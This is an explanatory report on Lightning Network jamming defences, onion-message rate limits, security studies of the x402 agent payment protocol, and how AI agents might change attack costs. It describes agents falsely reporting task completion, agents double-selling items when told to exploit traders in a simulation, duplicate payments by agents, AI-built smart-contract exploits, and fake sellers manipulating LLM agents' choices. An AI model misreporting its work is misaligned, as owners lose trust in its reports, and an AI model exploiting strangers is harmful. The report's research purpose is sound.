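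Limiting neighbours' payments remains a partial defence because, as Jestopher explains, it works only if everyone takes part. A node sees only its neighbours, so if an attacker's payments arrive through an honest neighbour, a limit on that neighbour also holds back honest payments. The neighbour would have to limit its own neighbours in turn, and so on back to the attacker. It is also hard to measure how many nodes use these limits, because nodes announce which protocol features they support but not which add-ons they run.

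Support for reputation between neighbours has arrived in stages. In 2023, LND began letting operators retrieve extra data about each payment, and Eclair began recording when it received and settled each one. By October 2025, according to Kirk-Cohen on the Bitcoin Optech podcast, LND passed the accountable signal along without reading or changing it, and Eclair could also set it. Kirk-Cohen was still adding support for the signal to LDK.

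Passing on the signal does not protect a channel unless the node also scores its neighbours. A node that has kept no records would need half a year to build a full history. The wider design is a draft change to the Lightning specification, BOLT 1280. In a discussion that began in April 2026, Kirk-Cohen described the unconditional fees that would accompany it as something the team still planned to deploy.

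Kirk-Cohen plans for nodes to announce that they support the signal, and for developers to make it mandatory once the network has upgraded. Until then, a node that ignores the signal could lose its reputation without its operator knowing why, because its neighbour would still count delays against it.

This transition could take a long time. Kumar (2026), in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, used the features each public node announced to work out which release it was running. After a new LND release, half of the nodes on older versions upgraded within 88 days and 76 per cent within a year. Core Lightning nodes took a median of 137 days. Among LND nodes, the smallest quarter took a median of 135 days and the largest quarter 75 days.

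A payment over four channels crosses three routing nodes. If each has a 76 per cent chance of having upgraded, all three have upgraded on only 44 per cent of routes. The real share is probably higher, because large nodes upgrade sooner and payments are more likely to pass through them.

Security warnings do little to speed up upgrades. In August 2026, Lightning Labs published ten warnings about flaws in older versions of LND. Two months later, 71 per cent of the nodes exposed when the warnings came out were still running an affected release. The largest waves of upgrades came about a day after Umbrel, a platform that packages Lightning software for home users, published a new LND version. Since few operators change their settings, a jamming defence would probably spread fastest if such platforms turned it on by default.

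Proposals to charge for failed payments have made less progress than those based on reputation. In the April 2026 discussion, roasbeef said such fees had not come into wide use because charging for every attempt is bad for users.

### How rate limits can punish honest neighbours

Every major Lightning implementation has a defence against abuse of another free resource, the onion message. These messages travel along hidden routes, as payments do, but carry information instead of money. Under BOLT 12, a newer standard for payment requests, a payer can use one to ask a merchant for an invoice. Onion messages are free to send and tie up no funds or payment slots, so an attacker could flood the network with them.

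The implementations therefore limit how many messages they handle. Core Lightning accepts up to four a second from each neighbour, and Eclair accepts ten. LDK sends them only when it has nothing more urgent to send. LND had finished its version by April 2026 but not yet released it. It gives each neighbour a queue of 50 messages and starts dropping some at random once the queue is 80 per cent full.

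These limits protect each node but not the message network. On 13 April 2026, erickcestari warned that the limits make onion message jamming possible. Once a flood sets them off, nodes drop honest messages along with the spam. The sender chooses the whole route, so a single message can pass back and forth between two honest nodes hundreds of times. Each node then sees the other as the source of the flood and starts dropping its messages.

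The sink attack did much the same to the 2024 reputation design, where the penalty also fell on honest neighbours.

erickcestari compared four remedies:

- **A fee for every message.** Nodes under attack would earn money from the flood. But neighbours would have to update their channel balance for each message, which would take one and a half round trips at each hop instead of half a round trip.
- **Shorter routes and allowances based on money.** Messages could cross at most three hops, and each neighbour's allowance would depend on how much money its public channels held. This would favour large operators and shut out nodes that have only private channels.
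- **Prepaid bandwidth.** A sender would pay every node on a route in advance for a session. A node could then tell which messages belonged to the same session, and could also take the money and refuse to forward them.
- **Warnings passed back along the route.** A node that received too many messages would tell the neighbour that sent them, which would then halve the allowance of whoever had passed them on, and so on towards the source.

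Teinturier and a developer who posts as tnull wanted to start with the fourth remedy, which Teinturier had proposed, because it was the simplest. erickcestari replied that attackers could use it against their victims and leave the network worse off than with no warnings. Another participant explained that if a message was bouncing between two honest nodes, the warnings would bounce between them too and never reach the attacker. That participant suggested limiting the number of warnings but acknowledged that the two nodes would already have cut each other off by then.

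Morehouse preferred fees. He thought rationing by protocol developers would always restrict some honest users and leave gaps for attackers, while fees would let nodes price their own resources. He added that onion messages were a second reason for developers to introduce the unconditional fees they had long discussed for payments.

Kirk-Cohen doubted that the same fees would work for payments and messages. Unlike a node that forwards a payment, a node that forwards a message gains nothing beyond the fee, so it could keep the fee and drop the message. Another participant replied that senders would learn to avoid such nodes. Message fees would also be harder to set. When a channel is jammed, its owner can estimate the lost routing fees, but dropped messages cause no loss that the protocol can measure. Kirk-Cohen urged developers to first simulate attacks on any proposal, because her team had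 learned the most about payment jamming that way.

A developer who posts as nothingmuch suggested prepaid tokens that each node would issue and later accept as payment. These would hide the sender's identity and work between nodes that share no channel. As with Riard's credentials for payments, however, a sender would need tokens from every node on the route and would have to trust each to honour them.

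Another participant proposed using reputation to set the rate limits, so that neighbours with a record of successful payments could send more messages. Someone replied that a node could build a good score by forwarding payments and then use it to send spam messages. A separate score for messages would not work either, because a node never learns whether a message it passed on led to a payment. It can only count messages per second, which the existing rate limits already do.

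## Security tests of the protocols AI agents pay with

x402, the most widely used protocol for payments by AI agents, has no channels or routing nodes. It settles each purchase as an ordinary blockchain transfer from buyer to seller, so nobody can jam it the way they can jam Lightning. Three groups who examined it in 2026 found other problems. Some let an attacker steal money, others let a buyer get a service for free, and many let someone impose costs on a stranger.

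### How an agent pays

An agent that wants a weather forecast from a paid service goes through five steps:

1. The agent requests the forecast. The server replies with the status code 402 (Payment Required), a price and an address to pay.
2. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
3. The server forwards the payment to a facilitator, which checks it.
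4. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The server delivers the forecast.

The exchange takes seconds, and the agent needs no account with the seller. It usually pays in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares steps 3 and 4 to a card payment, in which the bank first places a hold on the money and the merchant collects it later. But the check in step 3 places no hold, so the money stays in the agent's wallet and the agent can spend it elsewhere before step 4. Once the transfer settles, the buyer can't reverse it. On Lightning, by contrast, every node on the route locks money before the recipient gets paid. x402 therefore avoids stalled payments, but a seller may deliver something nobody has paid for.

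Lightning Labs has its own protocol for paid web requests, L402. The server replies to a request with a Lightning invoice and an access token. Paying the invoice gives the agent the payment secret, which it sends with the token when it repeats the request. The server can check this secret as a receipt without a facilitator. According to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*, L402 can handle smaller payments than x402, but far fewer large companies use it.

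In 2026, Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that created x402, handed the protocol over to the x402 Foundation, whose members include Visa and Mastercard. Block, whose Cash App supports Lightning payments, joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Who is paying

Few of these payments seem to come from AI agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted x402 payments on three blockchains for TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company. Known facilitators had settled 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million since May 2025, about 26 cents each on average. After Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained, about half the total value.

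A script that makes scheduled purchases leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent, so Hodge used a looser and a stricter test to estimate the agents' share of payments. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required the payer to keep this up for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. By these tests, agents made 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the remaining payments by value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The true share could be higher, because an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price would look like a script.

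The number of payments is an even weaker guide. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that it can't measure adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high count can produce one.

### What the researchers tested

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, built a working copy of the system and sent it more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations. They used local blockchains and a public test network where the money has no value. They also tested four public servers that accept test money and reviewed three software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to add x402 to their products.

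Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99 per cent of x402 payments. They drew up eight rules that a facilitator should follow, such as rejecting expired payments and limiting the fees it pays. They then sent altered payments and checked how each facilitator responded. All 15 broke at least one rule. Wang and colleagues identified 31 vulnerabilities from 49 violations. They demonstrated six and rated the other 25 as high risk without fully demonstrating them, because doing so could have harmed real businesses.

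The security firm V12 reviewed the code of the x402 SDKs, found 25 flaws and rated three of them critical, according to The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026).

| Kind of harm | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | V12's critical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | none | 1 facilitator, demonstrated | unlimited payments; misused logins |
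| Unpaid service | early delivery, reused payments, cached content | 12 facilitators, 2 demonstrated | worthless payments accepted on Solana |
| Griefing | buyer charged without service | 18 cases, 3 demonstrated | none |

Li and colleagues' fifth attack, which manipulates the catalogues where agents look for sellers, could lead to any of these harms.

### Theft

One of the busiest facilitators accepted payments from wallets that did not exist yet, along with instructions for creating them. It carried out those instructions from its own account without checking them, so a payer could have written instructions that moved the facilitator's funds. Wang and colleagues stopped testing once they had shown that the facilitator would sign a permission to spend its tokens. The operator acknowledged the flaw and began tightening its checks.

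V12's flaws put the agents' owners at risk. The SDKs' default client set no limit on what an agent could pay, so a malicious seller could ask for a wallet's entire balance of a supported token. An agent that signed payments automatically would have signed this one too, unless its developer had added a limit. A second flaw let a hostile server trick an agent into signing a login request that belonged to another site.

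An attacker first has to attract agents, which Li and colleagues found can be easy. They copied a public catalogue of x402 sellers and asked three language models to choose from a shortlist of ten. A single fake seller with a carefully written description won about 70 per cent of the choices. The rates for the three models were within three percentage points of each other, so the weakness probably lies in how agents search for sellers rather than in any one model.

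In a second test, the fake sellers had ordinary descriptions. Agents chose one of them 27.5 per cent of the time on average, and five together 60.2 per cent of the time. In the crowded category of cryptocurrency data, agents chose the five fake sellers only 13 to 20 per cent of the time, so competition offers some protection. These rates come from a simulated catalogue, and agents in real use may have other ways to judge a seller.

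### Service without payment

The blockchain accepts each signed payment only once, but a web server can accept the same payment many times if it keeps no record of it. One of the public servers that Li and colleagues tested delivered its product 248 times for a single payment of a tenth of a cent, which would have lost the seller about 25 cents in sales. The same mistake would cost far more for a service that is expensive to run, such as a large AI model.

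None of the three SDKs linked a payment to a particular product, so a buyer could pay for one item and reuse the payment to get others from the same server.

Two facilitators in Wang and colleagues' study confirmed payments that had never gone through. One did not check whether the buyer had enough money, and the other accepted a payment the buyer had already used. Ten more could approve a payment that later failed. Whether the seller lost anything would depend on when it delivered the product. One of Coinbase's official SDKs released the product straight after the check, and none of Coinbase's seven server SDKs could undo work already done for a buyer whose payment failed. *Free-Riding in the AI Economy* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces such problems to the mismatch between web requests, which servers answer at once, and blockchains, which take time to settle.

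V12 found a simpler error in the TypeScript code for facilitators on the Solana blockchain. The code didn't check what kind of instruction a payment contained. It accepted a permission to spend tokens later as if it were a transfer, so the seller would have received nothing.

A confirmed payment can still disappear if the blockchain discards its most recent blocks. Li and colleagues found that up to 5.18 per cent of deliveries went unpaid when servers delivered without waiting for confirmation. That figure largely reflects their assumption that 5 per cent of payments would be reversed. They saw no reversals on the public test network, so the result shows that delivering early is risky but not how often sellers would lose money.

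Sellers can also give their products away by accident. Many websites use intermediate servers that keep copies of pages to answer later requests faster. When the seller did not forbid copying, one widely used program of this kind returned the paid content for all 1,000 unpaid requests that Li and colleagues sent. It returned the content for none of them once the seller's response forbade copying.

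### Griefing

The griefing cases cost the buyer, the facilitator or the seller something, and the attacker usually gains little.

In the versions that Li and colleagues tested, anyone who sees a signed payment can submit it to the blockchain. If an outsider submits it before the facilitator does, the facilitator's attempt fails and the server treats the buyer as not having paid. The seller receives the money, but the buyer gets nothing and has no way to demand a refund. To see the payment, the attacker would have to control something that handles the request, such as a proxy or logging system.

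The attacker also pays a transaction fee, which Li and colleagues put at about one cent, so the griefing factor is the price of the purchase divided by one cent. This is about 26 for an average x402 payment but only 0.01 for the payment in their test, which was a hundredth of a cent. For purchases under about one cent, the attacker loses more than the victim.

A facilitator pays the blockchain fee even when a payment fails, and the sender pays nothing. The griefing factor, as Buterin defines it, is therefore infinite. Fourteen of the 15 facilitators submitted payments that were pointless or bound to fail, such as transfers of zero dollars.

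The sums have been small so far. By late December 2025, facilitators had paid about $202,000 in fees, including $5,800 on about 1.86 million failed payments, or about a third of a cent per failure. More than half of the failures on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, involved payments that someone had already used or cancelled, and only 57 addresses sent them. Wang and colleagues think this looks like automated reuse of old payments, but retries by honest software could produce the same pattern.

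An attacker can also make each payment more expensive to process. When payers attached programs to their payments, three facilitators paid to install those programs on the blockchain. The payer gets the installation for free, so some of these attackers would profit. A review published by Cantina, a security audit platform, found that a buyer could attach a very large block of data to a tiny payment and the facilitator would pay to process it. The reviewers recommended a size limit, and Coinbase fixed the problem.

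Not every facilitator bears these costs itself. Some charge sellers for settlement, so the attack would shift the expense to them.

If failed payments used up a facilitator's fee budget, it could not settle honest payments either, and sellers would not get paid. Wang and colleagues considered all 15 facilitators at high risk of this but did not test it on any of them.

A facilitator outage could affect many sellers at once. More than 93 per cent of the 53,576 servers in the study's payment data used a single facilitator. Coinbase's facilitator handled about half of the payments made through the 15 facilitators and about two-thirds of the money.

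Outsiders can cheaply exhaust the shared fee budget, much as they can the slots in a Lightning channel. But the budget is easier to defend, because a facilitator can top it up and can reject a bad payment before spending anything. A Lightning node can detect a bad payment only after committing a slot.

### Fixes and responses

Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say the main remedy for sellers is to deliver only once payment is certain. Li and colleagues also want servers to record each payment, and the product it was for, before delivering anything. On Base, they recommend waiting for at least three confirmations (later blocks that make a reversal less likely) for purchases under $1, and at least twelve for those over $10. In their tests, these waits were typically about 6 and 25 seconds. Sellers should also forbid intermediate servers from copying paid content.

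Facilitators should check a payment again just before they submit it, because it may have expired or the buyer may have spent the money since the first check. Wang and colleagues also recommend that facilitators reject pointless payments, cap the fees they pay and carry out only the types of transaction they have approved in advance.

Some fixes require changing the signed payment. If the payment named the facilitator, and the blockchain contract enforced this, an outsider could not submit it first. If it also named the product, a buyer could not use it for a different one. Li and colleagues suggest that catalogues check sellers' descriptions and make it harder for one seller to register under many names.

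The maintainers' responses have been uneven. Li and colleagues reported their findings privately to Coinbase but do not mention a reply. Wang and colleagues contacted 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026 and found no way to send the other a confidential report. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had together confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

V12 found three critical flaws, which the x402 Foundation fixed on 18 August, two months before V12 published them. The default client now limits each payment to $1 and accepts only dollar tokens that the SDK recognises. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks that used the flaws.

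However, the foundation published no security advisory for these flaws, and its release notes did not describe the changes as security fixes. The Hacker News found that, as of 23 October, developers who ran the standard automated check for the TypeScript version got no warning. GitLab did publish a notice about an earlier Solana flaw, *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026). Upgrades on Lightning were slow even after warnings, and developers who get no warning have even less reason to hurry.

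### Where deposits can be locked

Li and colleagues suggest that a seller reserve the buyer's money, deliver, and then collect, to speed up delivery. This would make x402 work more like a card hold. But a reservation ties up money, so the protocol also needs a rule for when the buyer gets it back.

A direct x402 payment locks nobody's funds, with one small exception. On Solana, a token account needs a deposit of about 25 cents, and some facilitators paid it to open new accounts. Wang and colleagues counted 37,959 such accounts, which held about $9,500 of the facilitators' money. The facilitator does not get the deposit back after a deadline, and the account's owner can close the account and keep the money. About 60 per cent of the accounts closed after fewer than three transfers, and five owners had created more than 1,000 each. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with automated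 abuse.

Schemes that combine many purchases into one settlement lock up more money. The fee for a transfer can exceed the price of a very small purchase, so x402 now offers batch settlement, which works like a one-way payment channel. The buyer puts money into an escrow contract on the blockchain and signs a voucher for the total owed so far with each request. The seller checks the vouchers as they arrive and uses the latest one to collect the money later.

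If a seller stops responding, the buyer can start a withdrawal and take back the rest of the deposit after a delay, which is one day in the x402 documentation's example configuration. The delay gives the seller time to submit the latest voucher, and a seller who stays offline for longer could lose what the buyer owes. In the same example, the seller's software submits vouchers every minute and handles refunds every hour, so a cooperative seller would normally return unused money much sooner.

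The buyer does most of the waiting, but the wait costs little. If idle money costs 1 per cent a month, as Riard and Naumenko assumed, locking $10 for a day costs a third of a cent. The cost could add up for an agent that keeps separate deposits with many sellers, but each seller can delay only the buyer's deposit with that seller.

The company that issues USDC can block an address from receiving or sending it. A review on Cantina of the batch settlement contract found that if either party to a channel is blocked, the channel's funds are stuck indefinitely. The other party cannot recover its share, and blocking one seller's address freezes all the channels that pay into it.

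Other companies have their own versions:

- **Circle**, which issues USDC, lets buyers pay from a prepaid balance. According to Circle's *Batched settlement*, a buyer with 100 USDC who authorises a payment of 10 immediately has only 90 to spend, but the seller can't use the 10 until Circle settles the batch.
- **FluxA** has buyers fund a wallet whose money they can withdraw only after a delay, according to FluxA's *Open Deferred Payments*. Each session also has a spending limit and an expiry date.
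- **Fortytwo** sells AI services whose price depends on the length of the answer. Fortytwo's *x402Escrow* describes locking the maximum price before each request. Answers range from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models generate), so a buyer may lock up to 100 times the final price.

Some sellers with variable prices can avoid escrow by using x402's "upto" option, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller takes what is due. Fireblocks' *x402 agent* warns that this lets the seller decide how much to take within the limit. The buyer avoids a lockup but has to trust the seller not to overcharge.

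| Payment method | What it locks | What releases the money | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct x402 | nothing, apart from some deposits on Solana | not applicable | nobody |
| x402 batch settlement | the buyer's deposit | a refund, or the end of the withdrawal delay | the buyer |
| Circle | each authorised payment | settlement of the batch | the seller |
| FluxA | the buyer's wallet balance | the end of the withdrawal delay | the buyer |
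| Fortytwo | the maximum price of a request | settlement of the request | the buyer |
| Lightning, including L402 | the payment amount in every channel on the route | the secret, a cancellation or the timelock | the buyer and every routing node |

It is hard to tell how much agents use the deposit schemes, because x402 usage figures count settlements and one batch settlement may cover thousands of purchases.

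Only Lightning ties up the money of people who are neither buying nor selling. Agents can use L402 to pay over it, or the Machine Payments Protocol, in which an agent approves a spending limit and then makes many small payments. Stripe and Tempo built the Machine Payments Protocol with contributions from Visa. Dune, a blockchain data company, reports that the payments company Lightspark has extended it to Lightning. Agents that pay over Lightning face the same jamming risk as everyone else on the network, and their own stalled purchases could lock other people's money.

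## What AI agents would change in the cost of an attack

No one has published a test in which AI agents jammed or griefed Lightning or any other payment system. Any estimate of what agents would change for payment channels therefore has to be inferred from related evidence, mostly from security research and online shops.

The nearest test, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), simulated a market for second-hand goods. In it, 100 AI agents traded with one another for 30 simulated days, then the model being tested took control of 20 of them for another week. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller could promise one phone to several buyers. Under ordinary instructions, agents running on all five models tried this. When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' deals that went through with an item missing or worse than described rose from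 15.4 to 33.4 per cent, and the agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week.

At least in a simulation, agents will harm strangers if someone tells them to. But these agents made money from the harm, while jammers usually don't, and the simulated market had no payment channels to block.

### Capital, fees and reputation

A jammer needs money in channels, and the minimum is the same for an AI agent as for a person or a script. *Channel jamming costs*, a breakdown by researchers who work on defences, puts that minimum at the smallest channel an honest node would normally accept, for each target. In LND that is 20,000 satoshis by default, or $20 at the $100,000 per bitcoin assumed earlier. Better planning can reduce the capital needed to lock up a channel's funds, but Ababneh and colleagues achieved their savings with ordinary optimisation, without AI agents.

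Demand for blockchain space sets on-chain fees. In Kumar's data, the median cost of opening a channel was 2,290 satoshis for channels that closed in 2024 and 309 for those that closed in 2026, a far larger change than clever software could produce. An agent could wait for cheap blocks, but others already do. A forced closure often leaves small outputs that anyone may collect after 16 blocks. Fees were high in 2023, and outsiders collected the outputs of that year's closures a median of 1,708 blocks (about 12 days) after the closure. In 85 per cent of cases, they used a cheaper block than the first one available. Since 2025, with fees low, the median wait has been 16 blocks, the minimum.

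If nodes adopt the reputation defence, a jammer will also have to pay the target in advance, and the amount would be the same for an agent as for a person. An agent could lower this cost only by finding a way to build reputation without paying for it, as in the sink attack on the 2024 design.

### Labour

Attacks took little labour even before AI agents existed. In 2018 a pseudonymous user called bitPico confirmed to CoinDesk that an automated "attack toolkit" was flooding Lightning nodes with traffic, and developers reported crashes around the same time (CoinDesk, *Lightning Is Being Attacked for Its Own Good*, 2018). Jager's jamming test in 2020 also ran from a script. An agent could therefore save only the hours spent writing such a script and changing it when something stops working.

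So far, agents have mainly changed the work of the people who maintain the software. In August 2026, a group called the Bitcoin Red Team used AI models to audit 390 open-source Bitcoin projects. After 27.5 hours, it had filed 4,962 findings and rated 720 of them critical or high, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Red Team Finds 85 Critical Flaws Across 390 Open Source Repos*. The AI tokens cost over $40,000, or roughly $100 per project. The team also reported 2.31 critical or high findings per person per hour, which implies about 310 hours of human work.

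Someone then has to check each finding. The Ethereum Foundation's security researchers also used agents to look for bugs, and one of the bugs they found could crash Ethereum software remotely. In *triage is the product* (2026), they say they were surprised by how little of the work went into finding bugs and how much went into separating real bugs from those that only looked real.

Lightning's developers have had the same experience. In late August 2026, Blockstream (2026), the company behind Core Lightning, said its developers had spent weeks sorting through a high volume of AI-generated vulnerability reports, several of which were real. This led to that month's advice to disconnect nodes that could not be upgraded. A report that takes minutes to generate can take an expert hours to check, so many false reports would resemble griefing even if their senders meant well.

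### Skill and adapting to defences

Agents have probably lowered the cost of skill the most, and the best measurements come from smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic in 2025, gave ten AI models copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed. Together the models produced working exploits for 207 of them. They then ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, all in simulation, and it found two new flaws. The runs cost $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw, and the average flaw was worth $1,847, for an average profit of $109 per flaw.

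Those prices are now a year old. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds in the six months between two versions of Claude. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested Anthropic's newer models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). With up to eight attempts at each, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking a simulated $35 million.

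Spending more does not always produce a better result. *CyberChainBench* (2026) reports costs and scores for several models on 541 cases based on real blockchain attacks.

| Test | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaws | $1.22 per contract | 2 flaws in 2,849 contracts |
| *CyberChainBench*, DeepSeek V4 | $0.37 per case | exploit score of 36.6% |
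| *CyberChainBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 per case | exploit score of 42.3% |
| *CyberChainBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 per case | exploit score of 20.2% |

Jamming a network without defences takes no new flaw, so these results have little bearing on it. Skill would matter more once nodes had defences. In 2024, exposing the weaknesses in the reputation design took invited developers, a search of billions of random cases and one researcher's insight. Agents could probably do some of this work for a few dollars a run, for both attackers and defenders.

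Smart contracts are unusually easy to practise attacks on. As *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains, Ethereum computes the same result every time from the same starting state, and anyone can copy a live contract into an isolated environment. An agent can therefore test an exploit before using it. An attacker on Lightning would get much poorer feedback, because the network hides channel balances and nodes don't share their reputation scores.

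Testers may also overlook griefing if they look only for profitable attacks. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing hand-written attacks on AI agents with opponents that adapt in pursuit of profit. This should expose weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss. But an opponent rewarded only for profit would have little reason to discover an attack that earns nothing.

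### Identities and the number of attackers

Many defences limit what each participant can do, so their strength depends on how much it costs one person to pose as many. Lightning has no identity checks, and Shikhelman and Tikhomirov argue, in an abstract posted by IACR (2022), the cryptologists' association, that such checks would contradict the network's emphasis on privacy. Kumar found one operator running 1,972 small nodes, a fifth of all public nodes, on a total of 1.4 bitcoin, or about 71,000 satoshis each. Nothing suggests the operator means harm, but the fleet shows how little money it takes to run many identities.

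Each of these nodes still needs a channel, so the cost of an identity on Lightning is mostly the cost of a channel, which AI doesn't reduce. Under the 2025 reputation design, a thousand nodes without a record get no more access to the protected part of a channel than one such node, although they could take up more of the general part.

Identities cost less in x402's seller catalogues than on Lightning. Li and colleagues estimate that the protocol charges about zero for adding fake sellers, so an attacker pays only for hosting and domain names. The attacker must also write listings that attract buyers. Language models do this well, so AI probably lowers the cost of identities more in these catalogues than on Lightning.

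AI agents may change the number of people able to attempt an attack more than the cost of each attempt. In February 2026 Lightning Labs released tools that let AI agents run Lightning nodes and make payments without human involvement (crypto.jobs, *Lightning Labs Open-Sources Tools Enabling AI Agents to Operate Bitcoin Lightning Nodes*, 2026). Someone who has never managed a channel could now ask an agent to manage one. Cheng and colleagues expect exploit development in general to need far less expertise as models like Mythos Preview spread. AI companies can block some harmful requests, but models that anyone can download are harder to control.

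### Why AI might change very little

There is a good case that any effect AI agents have on the cost of an attack matters little. Jamming has been public knowledge for eleven years and has cost very little throughout. The median on-chain cost of a channel fell by 94 per cent between 2020 and 2026, yet no documented malicious campaign followed. If the price had been deterring attackers, some should have acted once it fell. It seems more likely that few people want to jam Lightning, and AI agents do not give people a reason to.

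Better agents may draw attackers away from jamming, because theft is profitable and someone with a capable agent and a few thousand dollars can look for smart contracts to rob. Defenders can use the same agents to test a design before anyone depends on it or to monitor a node around the clock. Where nodes charge for access, attackers still have to pay in bitcoin, however good their software is.

This argument is convincing for Lightning as it stands, because an attack that is already close to free can't become much cheaper. It is weaker on motive, because even a rare motive could produce attackers if millions of people had the means, rather than a few thousand specialists. It is also weaker for a network with working defences, where attacks stay expensive only if nobody finds a way round them.

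### When bots held airline seats

Airlines have already dealt with automated free holds. Many let a customer reserve a seat for 30 minutes to several hours before paying. In seat spinning, someone repeatedly reserves seats without buying them, to hurt a competitor, force prices down or resell the seats. A held seat resembles a Lightning slot with an unfinished payment in it.

Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues describe attacks on booking sites run by their employer, the travel technology company Amadeus, in *When Features Gets Exploited*. In May 2022 attackers targeted a single flight, mostly with reservations for six people, and renewed each reservation as soon as it expired. When Amadeus limited reservations to four people, the attackers switched to groups of four. Amadeus then blocked requests by the technical characteristics of the browsers and devices that sent them. The attackers changed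 those characteristics, on average within 5.3 hours of each new rule, and continued until two days before departure.

Chiapponi and colleagues think the attackers probably used bots with some form of AI, but their evidence is the speed of the response. The attack was in 2022, before today's agents existed. If the attackers did not use AI, agents would add less to such an attack than the 5.3 hours might suggest. If they did, the case is an early example of how automated adaptation affects fixed rules.

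The airlines had more success against careless attackers. In October 2024, attackers used the same name for the first passenger in every reservation and changed only the birth date, so the bookings were easy to identify. In December, someone apparently working by hand used one set of names in different orders, with occasional misspellings, and Amadeus blocked those bookings too. Language models can invent varied and plausible passengers, so repeated names will probably become a less useful clue.

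Holding a seat remained free under every measure in these cases. The limit on group size only forced the attackers to make more free reservations. Chiapponi and colleagues recommend limiting how often a customer can use such features and allowing long holds only for trusted customers, such as members of loyalty schemes. They also suggest sending attackers to a decoy site where they would hold imaginary seats. Reserving long holds for loyal customers is similar to protecting part of a Lightning channel, and it works for the same reason, since a customer has to spend money to become loyal. Chiapponi and colleagues did not test deposits, so it is unclear from the airline cases whether a small refundable payment would have ended the attacks.

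Seat spinning has continued. TechRadar's *Plane tickets are getting more expensive* cites a 2025 report in which Thales attributes 27 per cent of all bot activity in the previous year to the travel industry. Thales sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Honest agents that tie up money

Agents may also tie up other people's money by accident, most easily by retrying a request that appears to have failed. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a request that times out may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without the result being visible yet. Retrying completes the task in the first case and duplicates it in the other two.

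*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment returned an error although it had gone through. In one run, the agent checked its payments and continued correctly. In another, it started again from the first coworker and paid that person twice. The extra $200 emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to its user's card.

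An agent that checks whether a request went through before retrying can still duplicate it. In a test in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's request to publish an announcement timed out. The agent checked the list of posts before publishing again, but the first request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after it began, so the announcement appeared twice. In another run, the agent had attached an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, and retrying did no harm.

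Payment protocols do not always require such a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a draft of the Machine Payments Protocol that recorded money as spent before sending the response. If the response was lost and the agent retried without a key, the protocol could count the payment twice. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which agents use for checkouts, requires a key in its main web interface but leaves it optional in a second interface for AI tools.

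The best models now make few of these mistakes. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 175 of 960 payment runs failed, and duplicate payments were the main cause in 55. Some sellers in the test deliberately provoked repeat payments, so not all 55 were plain accidents. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of 80 tasks without losing any money, while a weaker model, Beam 1.0, made a money error in ten tasks.

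These tests measure what the agent's owner loses. On Lightning, a mistaken retry could also tie up capacity in strangers' channels, because the sender cannot cancel a stalled payment. Suppose an agent gives up after a minute, asks the seller for a new invoice and pays that. If it does this twice and all three payments stall on a route of four channels, one purchase takes up 12 slots. No one has measured how often agents would do this.

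Deadlines could make jamming worse. In *BazaarBench*, agents with sales targets and deadlines agreed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 without them, and every model tried more often to promise one item to several buyers. A buying agent in a hurry might start several purchases at once and keep whichever finished first. On x402 it might pay for things it did not need, and on Lightning it would also lock up routing nodes' money for as long as the other purchases stayed open.

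Sellers' agents could cause delays too. If a selling agent accepts a payment and reveals the secret only after an hour of work, funds stay locked in every channel on the route for that hour. If the payment carried the accountable signal, the delay would also lower the reputations of the seller and the honest nodes that forwarded it.

The agent's owner might never find out, because an agent's reports can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week study of autonomous agents in a live environment, several agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.
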